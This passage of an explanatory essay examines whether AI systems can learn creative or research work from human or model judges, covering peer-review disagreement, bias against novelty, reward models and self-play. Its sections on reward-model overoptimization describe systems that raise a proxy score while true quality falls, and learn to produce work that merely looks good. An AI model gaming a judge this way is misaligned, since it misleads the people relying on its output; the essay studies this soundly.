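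The main difficulty is fatigue, which usually limits a search to 10 or 20 generations. Each generation also has few candidates, because only so many pictures fit on a screen, and a person has to listen to melodies one at a time and remember the earlier ones. By this standard, the skull's 74 generations would have been too many for one person, but Picbreeder's users could take over from one another.

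Inconsistent ratings are less of a problem. A person may rate the same picture differently an hour later, but in simulations that Takagi cites, such fluctuations had almost no effect on the search. He explains that the search only has to get close to the best result, because results the user can't tell apart are equally good for her purposes.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the work:

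- **Simpler marks.** Some systems ask for one of a few grades, or just ask the user to select the candidates she likes.
- **Shorter samples.** GenJam, a program that improvises jazz, lets a listener press a "good" or "bad" button while the music is playing. She can judge individual phrases without first hearing the whole melody.
- **Fewer questions.** One system for classifying flaws in stainless steel searched automatically and consulted a person only once every 100 generations.
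- **Predicted marks.** Some programs estimate the mark for a new candidate from the marks that the user gave to similar ones. They can then consider many more candidates than they show her. This was the most popular of the remedies in Takagi's count, with 16 papers.

In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2006), Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues used predicted marks in the design of a micromachine. They tried a set of fuzzy rules and four machine-learning methods as predictors. Such predictors do much the same job as a reward model, on a smaller scale.

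Another approach is to make people want to take part. The Tron site had a public "Hall of Fame", in which players gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat, and some visitors came back for more than 1,000 games. People seem less likely to review 1,000 machine-written research papers for fun.

Even a judge who never got tired would eventually be limited by her memory. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia articles in an order where the earlier ones help her understand the later ones. Eventually she begins to forget the earlier articles. Once she no longer remembers what a derivative is, for example, an article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow. Forgetting also makes novelty harder to judge, since a reader who has forgotten the twelfth story won't notice that the five-thousandth has the same plot.

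## Do human judges agree on what is new and interesting?

The argument against self-play outside closed games relies on human judgement being slow but sound. If judges are often wrong or can't agree, a trainer gains less by waiting for their verdicts.

Judges' scores can mislead for three reasons. A reader who marks a story down because she has a headache makes a *random error*, and another reader is as likely to err in the opposite direction. If every reader on a panel marks down stories told in an unfamiliar way, however good they are, the panel has a *shared bias*. If one reader loves ambiguous endings and another hates them, they have *differing tastes*, and neither is mistaken. More judges help with random error, but not with the other two.

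### The same paper, two committees

Disagreement is easy to measure in peer review, because organisers can send one paper to two groups of experts and compare their decisions. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, did this with about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment as programme chairs, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

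| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (in 2021, including 118 that authors withdrew) | 101 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. So the committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but in both years each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

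In 2014, reviewers also had to say whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact. This question is closer to asking whether the paper is new and interesting. The two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their overall quality scores. Part of the gap may come from the format, since the impact question allowed only two answers and the quality scale had ten points.

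Even people who know the papers well can still disagree about them. In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the papers' relative merits roughly a third of the time.

Similar disagreement probably exists at ICLR, another machine learning conference. In *The Review Lottery*, a preprint, independent researcher Huang (2026) used public scores for 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 to estimate that a second committee would have reached a different decision 20 to 25% of the time. The estimates showed no clear trend while submissions grew 24-fold. The true figure may be higher, because the method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper, and the actual figure was 26.6%.

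### What it costs to average out error

Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper.

Fitting this to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once a trainer has corrected for leniency, then, about half of the variation in scores reflects a view that reviewers share, and half is personal. If the personal parts are independent of one another, averaging k reviewers divides their variance by k. The shared view then accounts for

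1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/k)

of the variation in the average, which is very nearly k/(k + 1). The table assumes, as before, that an expert needs 12 hours to judge a paper:

| Reviewers per paper | Share of variation that reflects the shared view | Hours per paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12 |
| 3 | 75% | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | 108 |
| 99 | 99% | 1,188 |

A trainer wouldn't need 99 reviewers for every paper, because random errors also tend to cancel across papers. A learner can therefore pick up a general pattern from many papers with one verdict each.

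Choosing the best result is harder. When each paper has only one reviewer, a paper that scores four points above average will typically be only about two points above average by the standard reviewers share. The other two points reflect that reviewer's own opinion. A system that generated a thousand papers and kept the highest-scoring one would therefore be selecting largely for a reviewer's enthusiasm.

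The formula may also overestimate agreement between groups of reviewers. It predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the average scores of two independent groups of three reviewers, but the observed figure in 2014 was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare the 0.55 with 0.50, the prediction for two single reviewers. The shortfall may arise because reviewers on the same committee discuss a paper and move towards one another's scores. Huang points out that a model of this kind then wrongly counts their agreement as quality that each of them saw independently.

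### Mistakes that judges share

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied bias by redesigning a real grant competition at an American medical school. Applicants submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 accomplished researchers at the school scored about 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it, so they couldn't favour friends or copy colleagues.

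To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian give each proposal standard medical keywords. They then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose slightly with novelty at first, but the most novel fifth of proposals did badly. A straight line fitted to the data puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one, a large gap when the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6.

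This estimate is less secure than the random assignment might suggest, because the researchers could randomise who judged a proposal but not how novel it was. They adjusted for each proposal's topic, length and author's record, among other things, which limited the analysis to 689 of the 2,130 scores. They also can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

If the penalty is a bias, adding judges makes the result worse. Suppose a bold proposal deserves an 8 and a safe one a 7, but every judge takes two points off bold proposals. Each score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of two points.

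| Judges | How often the bold proposal wins without the bias | How often it wins with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 9 | 86% | 14% |
| 25 | 96% | 4% |

A single biased judge picks the better proposal about a third of the time by luck, but a panel of 25 such judges almost never does. A system that learned from such a panel would learn to avoid bold ideas, and would learn this faster from a larger panel.

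Scores also depend on who sits on the panel. Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose research was furthest from it, probably because they noticed more problems. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone moved them by an average of 32 places out of 150.

### Recognition that comes late

Penalizing novelty would do little harm if novel work seldom turned out well. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked how often others cited 661,643 research articles from 2001 over 15 years. They counted an article as novel if its references included a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. They classed the top 1% in each field as highly novel. About 89% of articles had no new pair.

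Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that highly novel articles had 57% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% in their field than articles that cited no new pair of journals. They also had 15% higher odds of finishing in the bottom tenth for citations rather than the middle. In the first year or two after publication, however, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be in the top 1%. Much of their eventual success came from citations in other fields, and in their own field they had no significant advantage even after 15 years.

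This evidence comes from citations rather than judges' scores, and the published articles had already passed peer review. The method also counted a new pair of journals only if someone reused it within three years, which leaves out some of the new combinations that led nowhere. Even so, the results suggest how low average scores for novel work could be partly fair and still lead judges to reject important work. Novel work fails more often, but it also produces more than its share of the greatest successes. Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators' scores were no more spread out for novel proposals than for others, so the evaluators may not have anticipated this wider range of outcomes. A system that learned from early judgments would tend to abandon novel work before anyone knew its value.

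Bias of this kind also complicates the usual assumption that judges should agree. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They argue that if judges are going to make mistakes anyway, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected every time.

### Judges who can see each other's choices

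Averaging works best when judges make up their minds separately. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested what happens when judges can see each other's choices. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

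The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world. In the first run the songs appeared in random positions, and in the second the most downloaded songs appeared at the top. Both times, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than among people who chose independently, and a song's success varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the independent group. Those halves were about the same size as the worlds, so small samples alone don't explain the extra variation. Both effects were stronger in the second run.

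Visitors to any one world would have appeared to largely agree about the best songs, but visitors to another world, with the same range of tastes, might have agreed on different ones. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed people a false ranking in which the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

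Influence of this kind makes a crowd less informative than the same number of independent judges. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred judges are only about as accurate as five independent ones, and a million would be hardly any better. In principle, a trainer can easily prevent this influence by hiding everyone else's verdict until a judge has given her own. This is harder to do with verdicts that already exist, such as sales, citations or likes.

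### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

A research idea is especially hard to judge because its value depends on experiments that nobody has run. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 language technology researchers wrote their own ideas and reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had produced them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system chose the model's ideas by generating 4,000 rough ones on each topic, removing duplicates and running a tournament to find the best. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the researchers' ideas.

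For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers then carried out ideas that the organisers had assigned to them at random, some by experts and some by the model. Reviewers scored the completed projects, which made it possible to compare scores for the same ideas before and after. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives the average changes:

| | Machine's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
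| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. For effectiveness, they had led 6.00 to 4.83 but then trailed 4.13 to 4.78, although the final difference was not statistically significant. Even their novelty ratings fell, perhaps because judges can see more clearly how much of a project is new once it is finished.

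The reviewers had erred mostly by overrating the machine's ideas, so a larger panel would have made the same mistake with more confidence. A system that received the first set of scores as its reward would have learned to write proposals that look good. The second set would have been a better reward, but someone had to do the research first. These ideas came from a 2024 system, and ideas from newer models may well hold up better, but reviewers would still have to guess at the results from a proposal.

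### Panels, audiences and taste

In fiction and painting, there is usually no later experiment that could show the judges were wrong. Psychologists who study creativity often use a method called *consensual assessment*, which Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. People with experience in a field independently rate the same set of works, comparing the works with one another and using their own sense of what is creative. If the ratings agree well enough, the researchers treat each work's average rating as a measure of its creativity.

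Such an average can be reliable even if the judges agree only weakly. If the ratings of any two judges have a correlation of 0.25, the averages of two panels of ten will have a correlation of

(10 × 0.25)/(1 + 9 × 0.25) = 0.77.

A trainer could therefore get a fairly stable target from ten people who often disagree. But a panel of painters may agree partly because they went to similar art schools, and another group of ten could be just as consistent while preferring different pictures.

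In a recent study, Silvia Rondini, a cognitive scientist at the University of Barcelona, and her colleagues showed an abstract prompt, such as two lines or a dot, to visual artists, other people and an AI image model, and asked for a drawing based on it. Human judges rated the drawings on qualities such as originality, vividness and how pleasing they were. Rondini told Nautilus that artists scored highest, followed by other people, then the model when a person supplied the idea and, far behind, the model when it had to come up with its own.

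The judges evidently shared enough of a standard to tell these groups apart. But ranking groups is easier than ranking individual drawings, because personal preferences largely cancel out over many works. Training requires judgements of individual drawings, since a system has to learn which of its own drawings is better.

When readers' tastes really differ, the average rating may be the wrong target. Suppose half of a magazine's readers would give a strange story 9 out of 10 and the other half would give it 1, while everyone would give a conventional story 6. The strange story averages 5, so a system that maximizes the average will write the conventional one, and no reader will get a story she would rate 9. Surveying more readers would make the averages more precise but would not solve this problem.

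Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose three readers rank stories A, B and C as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | A | B | C |
| Reader 2 | B | C | A |
| Reader 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, even though each reader has been careful and consistent. A system that always moved to the story most readers preferred to its last one would keep cycling through the three, like the learner that played rock-paper-scissors against its latest copy. A developer can avoid the cycle by deciding whose taste to serve, but she can't work out whose it should be by collecting more verdicts.

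### Can judges at least recognise failures?

Judges may disagree mostly about work of middling quality. If they can reliably reject clear failures, a system could still learn a lot from their judgments, particularly early on, when most of what it produces is bad.

There is some evidence that judges agree more about the best and worst work than about the rest. After the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the people who had overseen the reviews of the 203 papers on which the committees split, and received feedback on 99. In 48% of responses, the respondent thought the paper was borderline and the committees did not really disagree. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% thought the other committee was right. In the music experiment, the worst songs rarely did very well and the best rarely did very badly, but almost any result was possible for the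 rest.

Borderline papers explain only part of the disagreement at NeurIPS. The people recommending decisions could mark papers whose decisions might easily go the other way. Counting disagreements over those papers as agreement lowers the rate of disagreement from 23% to 16%. For 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

Measured against chance, the 2021 committees were no better at spotting bad papers than good ones. A committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other had rejected, and rejected 50.6% of those that the other had accepted. This makes rejections look more reliable, but the committees rejected most papers, so random decisions would have produced figures of 22.7% and 77.3%. Both actual figures are about a third lower than that. Few people submit obvious nonsense to NeurIPS, however, so the experiment doesn't test how reliably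 reviewers would reject it.

Citations support the reply slightly more. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for the 2014 submissions seven years later. Reviewers' quality scores had almost no correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05), but the correlation was 0.22 among the 680 traceable rejected papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. This seems to overstate how well the reviewers identified poor papers, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. One rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Accepted papers also have a narrower range of scores, which tends to lower the correlation regardless of the reviewers' skill.

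The reply is weakest for the best papers. Committees in 2021 could recommend the most notable papers for a talk or a spotlight, partly on the basis of how many people would find them interesting. Of the papers that two committees reviewed, 51 received such a recommendation from at least one committee. Only three received it from both, and for 26 the other committee wanted to reject the paper. If the conference had accepted only recommended papers, the committees' agreement would have been 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for their actual decisions. A system that learned from judges like these could probably become competent, but to surpass the best human work, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, it would increasingly depend on the distinctions they make least consistently.

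## Can a trained model stand in for the human judge?

People judge too slowly to score every result, but they could judge a sample, and a model could learn to predict their verdicts on the rest. Developers already train language models this way. If the predictions stayed accurate while a system was training on them, Premise 4 would be false, because a fast model could replace the human judge.

### Turning choices into scores

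Reward models usually learn from choices between two results, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each story has a score, r, and the chance that a reader prefers story A to story B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 1.1 and the chance is 75%.

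A reward model is a neural network that scores each story. Training penalizes the network by −ln P, where P is the probability it assigned to the reader's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.29 if the reader picks A and 1.39 if she picks B. If three-quarters of readers prefer A, the total penalty is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

The scores can also be used to predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A scores 1.1 more than B, and B scores 1.1 more than C, the formula predicts that 90% of readers would prefer A to C. The network can also score a story that nobody has read, but the score is likely to be accurate only if the story resembles ones that people have compared.

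A trained model can save human judges a lot of reading. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that they improved steadily beyond that number. If judges spend five minutes on each of the two pieces in a comparison, a hundred of them could make 2,000 comparisons in less than half a working day and 100,000 in about 21 working days. The reward model could then score millions of stories without anyone having to read them. But the judges have to keep supplying new comparisons, because training on the same ones four times brought no improvement, while using four times as many helped substantially.

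A single score per story can't represent differing tastes. For the three readers whose majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the formula fits best when all three stories have the same score, so a trainer can't learn from the scores what any of the readers likes. The strange story that half of a magazine's readers loved and half hated would also score the same as the conventional one, because each would win half of the comparisons and the choices don't record how strongly anyone felt.

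### Using a language model's sense of what is interesting

A general-purpose language model might be able to judge without being trained on specially collected human verdicts. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024) argue in *OMNI* that such models have already absorbed human notions of what is interesting, because people write so much about what interests or bores them. Their system uses a language model to choose what a much simpler agent should practise.

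The agent learns by trial and error in a simulated world with a long list of possible tasks. If it always practised whatever it was learning fastest, it could spend its time on minor variations of one task. After learning to collect one piece of wood, it could go on to collect two, then three, and make progress each time.

OMNI first measures the agent's progress at each task. It keeps a running average of the success rate and a second average that changes more slowly. It passes both through the function f(p) = 0.9p/(0.8p + 0.1) and takes the absolute difference. The function gives more weight to early progress, so a gap between 0% and 10% counts as 0.5, while a gap between 90% and 100% counts as 0.012. Because OMNI ignores the sign of the difference, the agent also returns to tasks that it is forgetting.

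OMNI then labels the task with the highest success rate as interesting and asks the language model which of the others would be boring to someone who can already do that task. It repeats both steps on the unlabelled tasks until every task has a label. It then cuts the weight of each boring task to a thousandth of its value, so the agent hardly ever practises it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in three worlds:

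- Crafter is a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. The researchers kept 15 of its tasks as interesting ones and added 90 boring repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed.
- BabyAI is a grid of small rooms, with 1,364 tasks such as opening a door and then picking up a ball.
- AI2-THOR is a realistic simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks. Here GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

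The table gives the median number of tasks learned across ten runs. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20% in the first two worlds or 60% in the kitchen.

| | Random tasks | Tasks with the most progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
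| Kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, although they hardly practised them, because an agent that can make one stone sword can usually make two.

These results are limited evidence that a language model can judge what is interesting. The researchers decided which Crafter tasks were interesting, and their instructions to GPT-3 included worked examples in which repeating a known skill was uninteresting. When they replaced the language model with a hand-written rule that encoded their own labels, the agents did about equally well. The language model could therefore apply a simple distinction that people had already drawn, but the experiment didn't test whether it could spot an interesting task that nobody had described. GPT-4 got no examples in the kitchen, but most of the random tasks in the comparison were too hard for the agent, so some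 of GPT-4's advantage probably came from suggesting feasible tasks.

OMNI also gives the agent little incentive to fool the judge. The simulator rewards the agent for completing a task, so the agent gains nothing by making a dull task look interesting. By contrast, a system that writes stories for a model judge benefits from a high score even if the story doesn't deserve it.

### When the score rises and quality falls

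Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when a system is optimized to score highly with a reward model. Buying enough verdicts from people would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human judges and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's choices.

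In the simpler of their two methods, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the small reward model picks the best. The KL divergence between this procedure and the original language model is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the average true quality of the chosen answers closely follows the curve

true quality = d(a − b·d),

where zero is the quality of an average answer from the original model. The constant a describes how much selection helps at first, and b how quickly it starts to backfire. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b. The table shows two illustrative cases, both with a = 1:

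| Answers to choose from | d | True quality if b = 0.1 | True quality if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 2.5 | −1.3 |
| 7 × 10⁴³ | 10.0 | 0 | −15.0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The last two rows are far beyond anything they tested. With b = 0.1, nobody could generate enough answers to reach the peak, but b was larger for smaller reward models, and some of those passed their peak in the experiments. Meanwhile, the small model's own score kept rising, so a trainer who watched only that score would have seen steady improvement.

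Part of the gap between the two scores comes from the selection effect also seen in peer review, in which choosing the highest score partly selects for lucky errors. If those errors follow a bell curve, this effect makes progress slower than it looks but can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training examples, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length stops helping.

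Their second method, reinforcement learning, produced a similar rise and fall along the curve d(a − b·ln d). At any given distance from the start, true quality was about the same with the KL penalty as without it, so in effect the penalty only stopped training earlier. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

New verdicts should help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that if training covers the same distance in k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh comparisons, true quality ends up b·d·ln k higher than with a single round. Each doubling of k adds the same amount. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round. Repeated rounds would also bring back some of the waiting that reward models were supposed to remove, because people would have to judge the system's latest work in each one.

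These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

### How much do more verdicts help?

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a similar experiment with more recent models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the people, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest true quality it reached.

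Peak quality grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%, and doubling it from there would take 300,000⁴ comparisons, or about 8 × 10²¹. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted the results about equally well, and doubling ln M from its value at 300,000 would take 90 billion comparisons. Under either formula, the first few thousand comparisons improve quality far more than the next few thousand.

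Aouad and colleagues also derive the pattern from a simplified theory, in which the possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(K, ln M),

where K is the KL divergence from the original language model. Too little selection wastes verdicts that people have already given. Once K exceeds about ln M, further selection can't bring much more real improvement, and it risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. With 300,000 comparisons, that point comes at a K of about 12.6.

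Even a perfect judge would face this kind of limit. If the quality of a model's stories follows a bell curve, the best of n stories is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above average when n is large. AlphaGo Zero avoided the limit because each improved network became the starting point for the next round. A language model retrained on its own best stories could do the same, but its new stories might differ so much from the old ones that the reward model would need new verdicts.

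When Aouad and colleagues made the choices inconsistent, so that about a third of them favoured the worse answer, peak quality still grew in much the same way. This is encouraging for human judges, but it simulated only random error, not a bias that all judges share. Neither this study nor that of Gao and colleagues used human judges. Both measured how much is lost when one model imitates another, and the loss from imitating people could be larger.

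### Long, tidy and confident answers

Some errors of model judges are easy to predict. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine judges on 150 examples in which an answer's length, formatting or tone could mislead them, with 50 examples of each kind. Each judge worked both without a rubric and with one. The table shows how often it preferred the right answer, where guessing would score 0.50:

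| Judge | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| RM-R1 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Nemotron-BRRM | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Without a rubric, most of the judges did no better than chance, and two did clearly worse. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly in only 28% of the formatting examples, well below the 50% expected from chance. RM-R1 and Nemotron-BRRM are reward models built specifically for judging, but even with a rubric they did worse than nearly all the general-purpose models.

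The examples were chosen to be misleading, so a judge that scores 0.50 on them may still be useful on ordinary answers. With 150 examples, the sampling error is about eight percentage points either way, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The gains from rubrics are too large and consistent to be due to chance, but even with rubrics the best judge was wrong about one time in six.

A rubric works best when someone can say in advance what a good answer contains. For a summary of a medical article, it might list the main result, the number of patients and the side effects. For a short story, it might ask for a consistent narrator and an unexpected ending, but a dull story could easily meet both criteria, and a great one might make its narrator inconsistent on purpose. The test also used existing answers. A system trained against the rubric would learn the easiest way to meet each criterion, and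 could produce answers with flaws that none of the 150 examples contained.

### Recognising something new

A reward model is most likely to fail on work unlike anything people have judged before, which is the work that matters most here. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, each answer's quality is independent of the others', so judging some answers gives no information about the rest. A reward model would have to treat any answer people hadn't compared as average. Real reward models do better because similar stories tend to be similarly good, but this helps less when a story is less like the ones people compared.

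Showing the judge what came before at least helps it catch repetition. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a successor to OMNI, uses language models to write both new tasks and the code for the simulated worlds where agents attempt them. It then finds the most similar tasks in its archive and prompts a language model to judge whether the new one is interesting by comparison. A judge with this information could have detected that Karpathy's ten reflections on a book were nearly the same.

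According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, the system had invented more than 200 tasks when the researchers stopped it because of the cost of computing. The tasks included a version of football with two goals and clearing dishes from tables in a crowded restaurant. Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, objected that the language models behind the system had learned from human data and no longer changed, which limits how inventive it can be. Julian Togelius of New York University called such models "super normie", but thought this might help them choose things that are new without being too new. That would suit a practice curriculum better than a search for a great novel.

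A related worry is that language models all write alike, in which case a judge built from one might rate the usual answer highest. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) became the best-known paper to claim that models write alike. It argued that their responses to its main example, the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", fell into just two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reexamined that example and didn't find the two clusters, either by statistical methods or by labelling what each response compared time to.

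Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the paper's baseline, which was the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them. Some excess similarity remained, and they don't claim to have settled whether the effect is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied, so a system might avoid some of the sameness without retraining. It would still need a judge to tell good surprises from bad ones.

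In some fields, such as chess, a program can calculate part of what makes a result surprising, though no program can do this for a novel or a peace plan. In 2025, researchers used rewards from a chess engine to train a model to compose chess puzzles, then had chess experts assess the results. An engine can confirm that a puzzle has a single solution and can detect a winning move that looks like a blunder at first. Such moves are a large part of what people enjoy in a puzzle.

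Citations record many judgments that people have already made about research, and a 2026 project trained a model on them to judge scientific ideas. Such a model can rate an idea immediately, but it can only learn to value what earlier scientists cited. If it were trained on citations from the first year or two after publication, it would also learn to undervalue highly novel work.

### Agents with no task and no judge

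An agent could also decide for itself what is worth doing, without a judge. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task, score or reward. In the main experiment, 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours alone on the island. The island and the agent's conversation were reset every hour, so the agent carried forward only its own files.

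The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled with the rock and spelled out words in cubes. They also ran experiments. One agent found that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes, and repeated the throw to confirm this.

The researchers then gave each agent four set tasks, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 identical agents that had never seen the island:

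| | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest point | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The language model hadn't changed, so the improvement had to come from the notes. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by deleting every mention of the cube-making trick from one agent's notes. The number of towers it built fell from six to two on average, while its results on the other three tasks stayed the same. Six agents had also discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown mid-jump, which the people who built the island hadn't known.

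Nobody had to judge whether these activities were interesting, but the agents still had some human direction, because their instructions described them as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The island's physics also gave them quick and reliable feedback, since a tower either stands or falls. The other group had no experience of the island, so the comparison can't show that the agents learned more from choosing their own activities than they would have from 30 hours of assigned ones.

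False beliefs survived when an agent didn't test them again. One agent wrote in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted that belief. Another agent concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no air.

The agents could also become narrow in what they judged worth doing. One spent most of its second 15 hours laying out a different pattern on the ground each hour, from stars to constellations. Another made a picture every hour for 25 hours in a row, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. It checked its list each time to avoid repeating itself, so every picture was new, but in 30 hours it never learned to jump onto a platform.

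## Can language models improve by setting themselves open-ended tasks?

The agents on the simulated island chose their own activities, but nobody retrained the language model behind them. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models on tasks that the models invent. A model acts as the *proposer* and sets a task, then the same model or a copy of it acts as the *solver* and attempts it. Training then adjusts both. Some of these systems use a program to check the answers, but in 2026 several groups tried to do without one.

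### Tasks that a program can check

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model act as both proposer and solver of tasks based on short Python programs. For example, the proposer might write a program that reverses a list and choose the list 3, 1, 2 as its input. Python runs the program and gets 2, 1, 3. The solver has to predict this output from the program and the input. In other tasks, the solver has to find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples of what it does.

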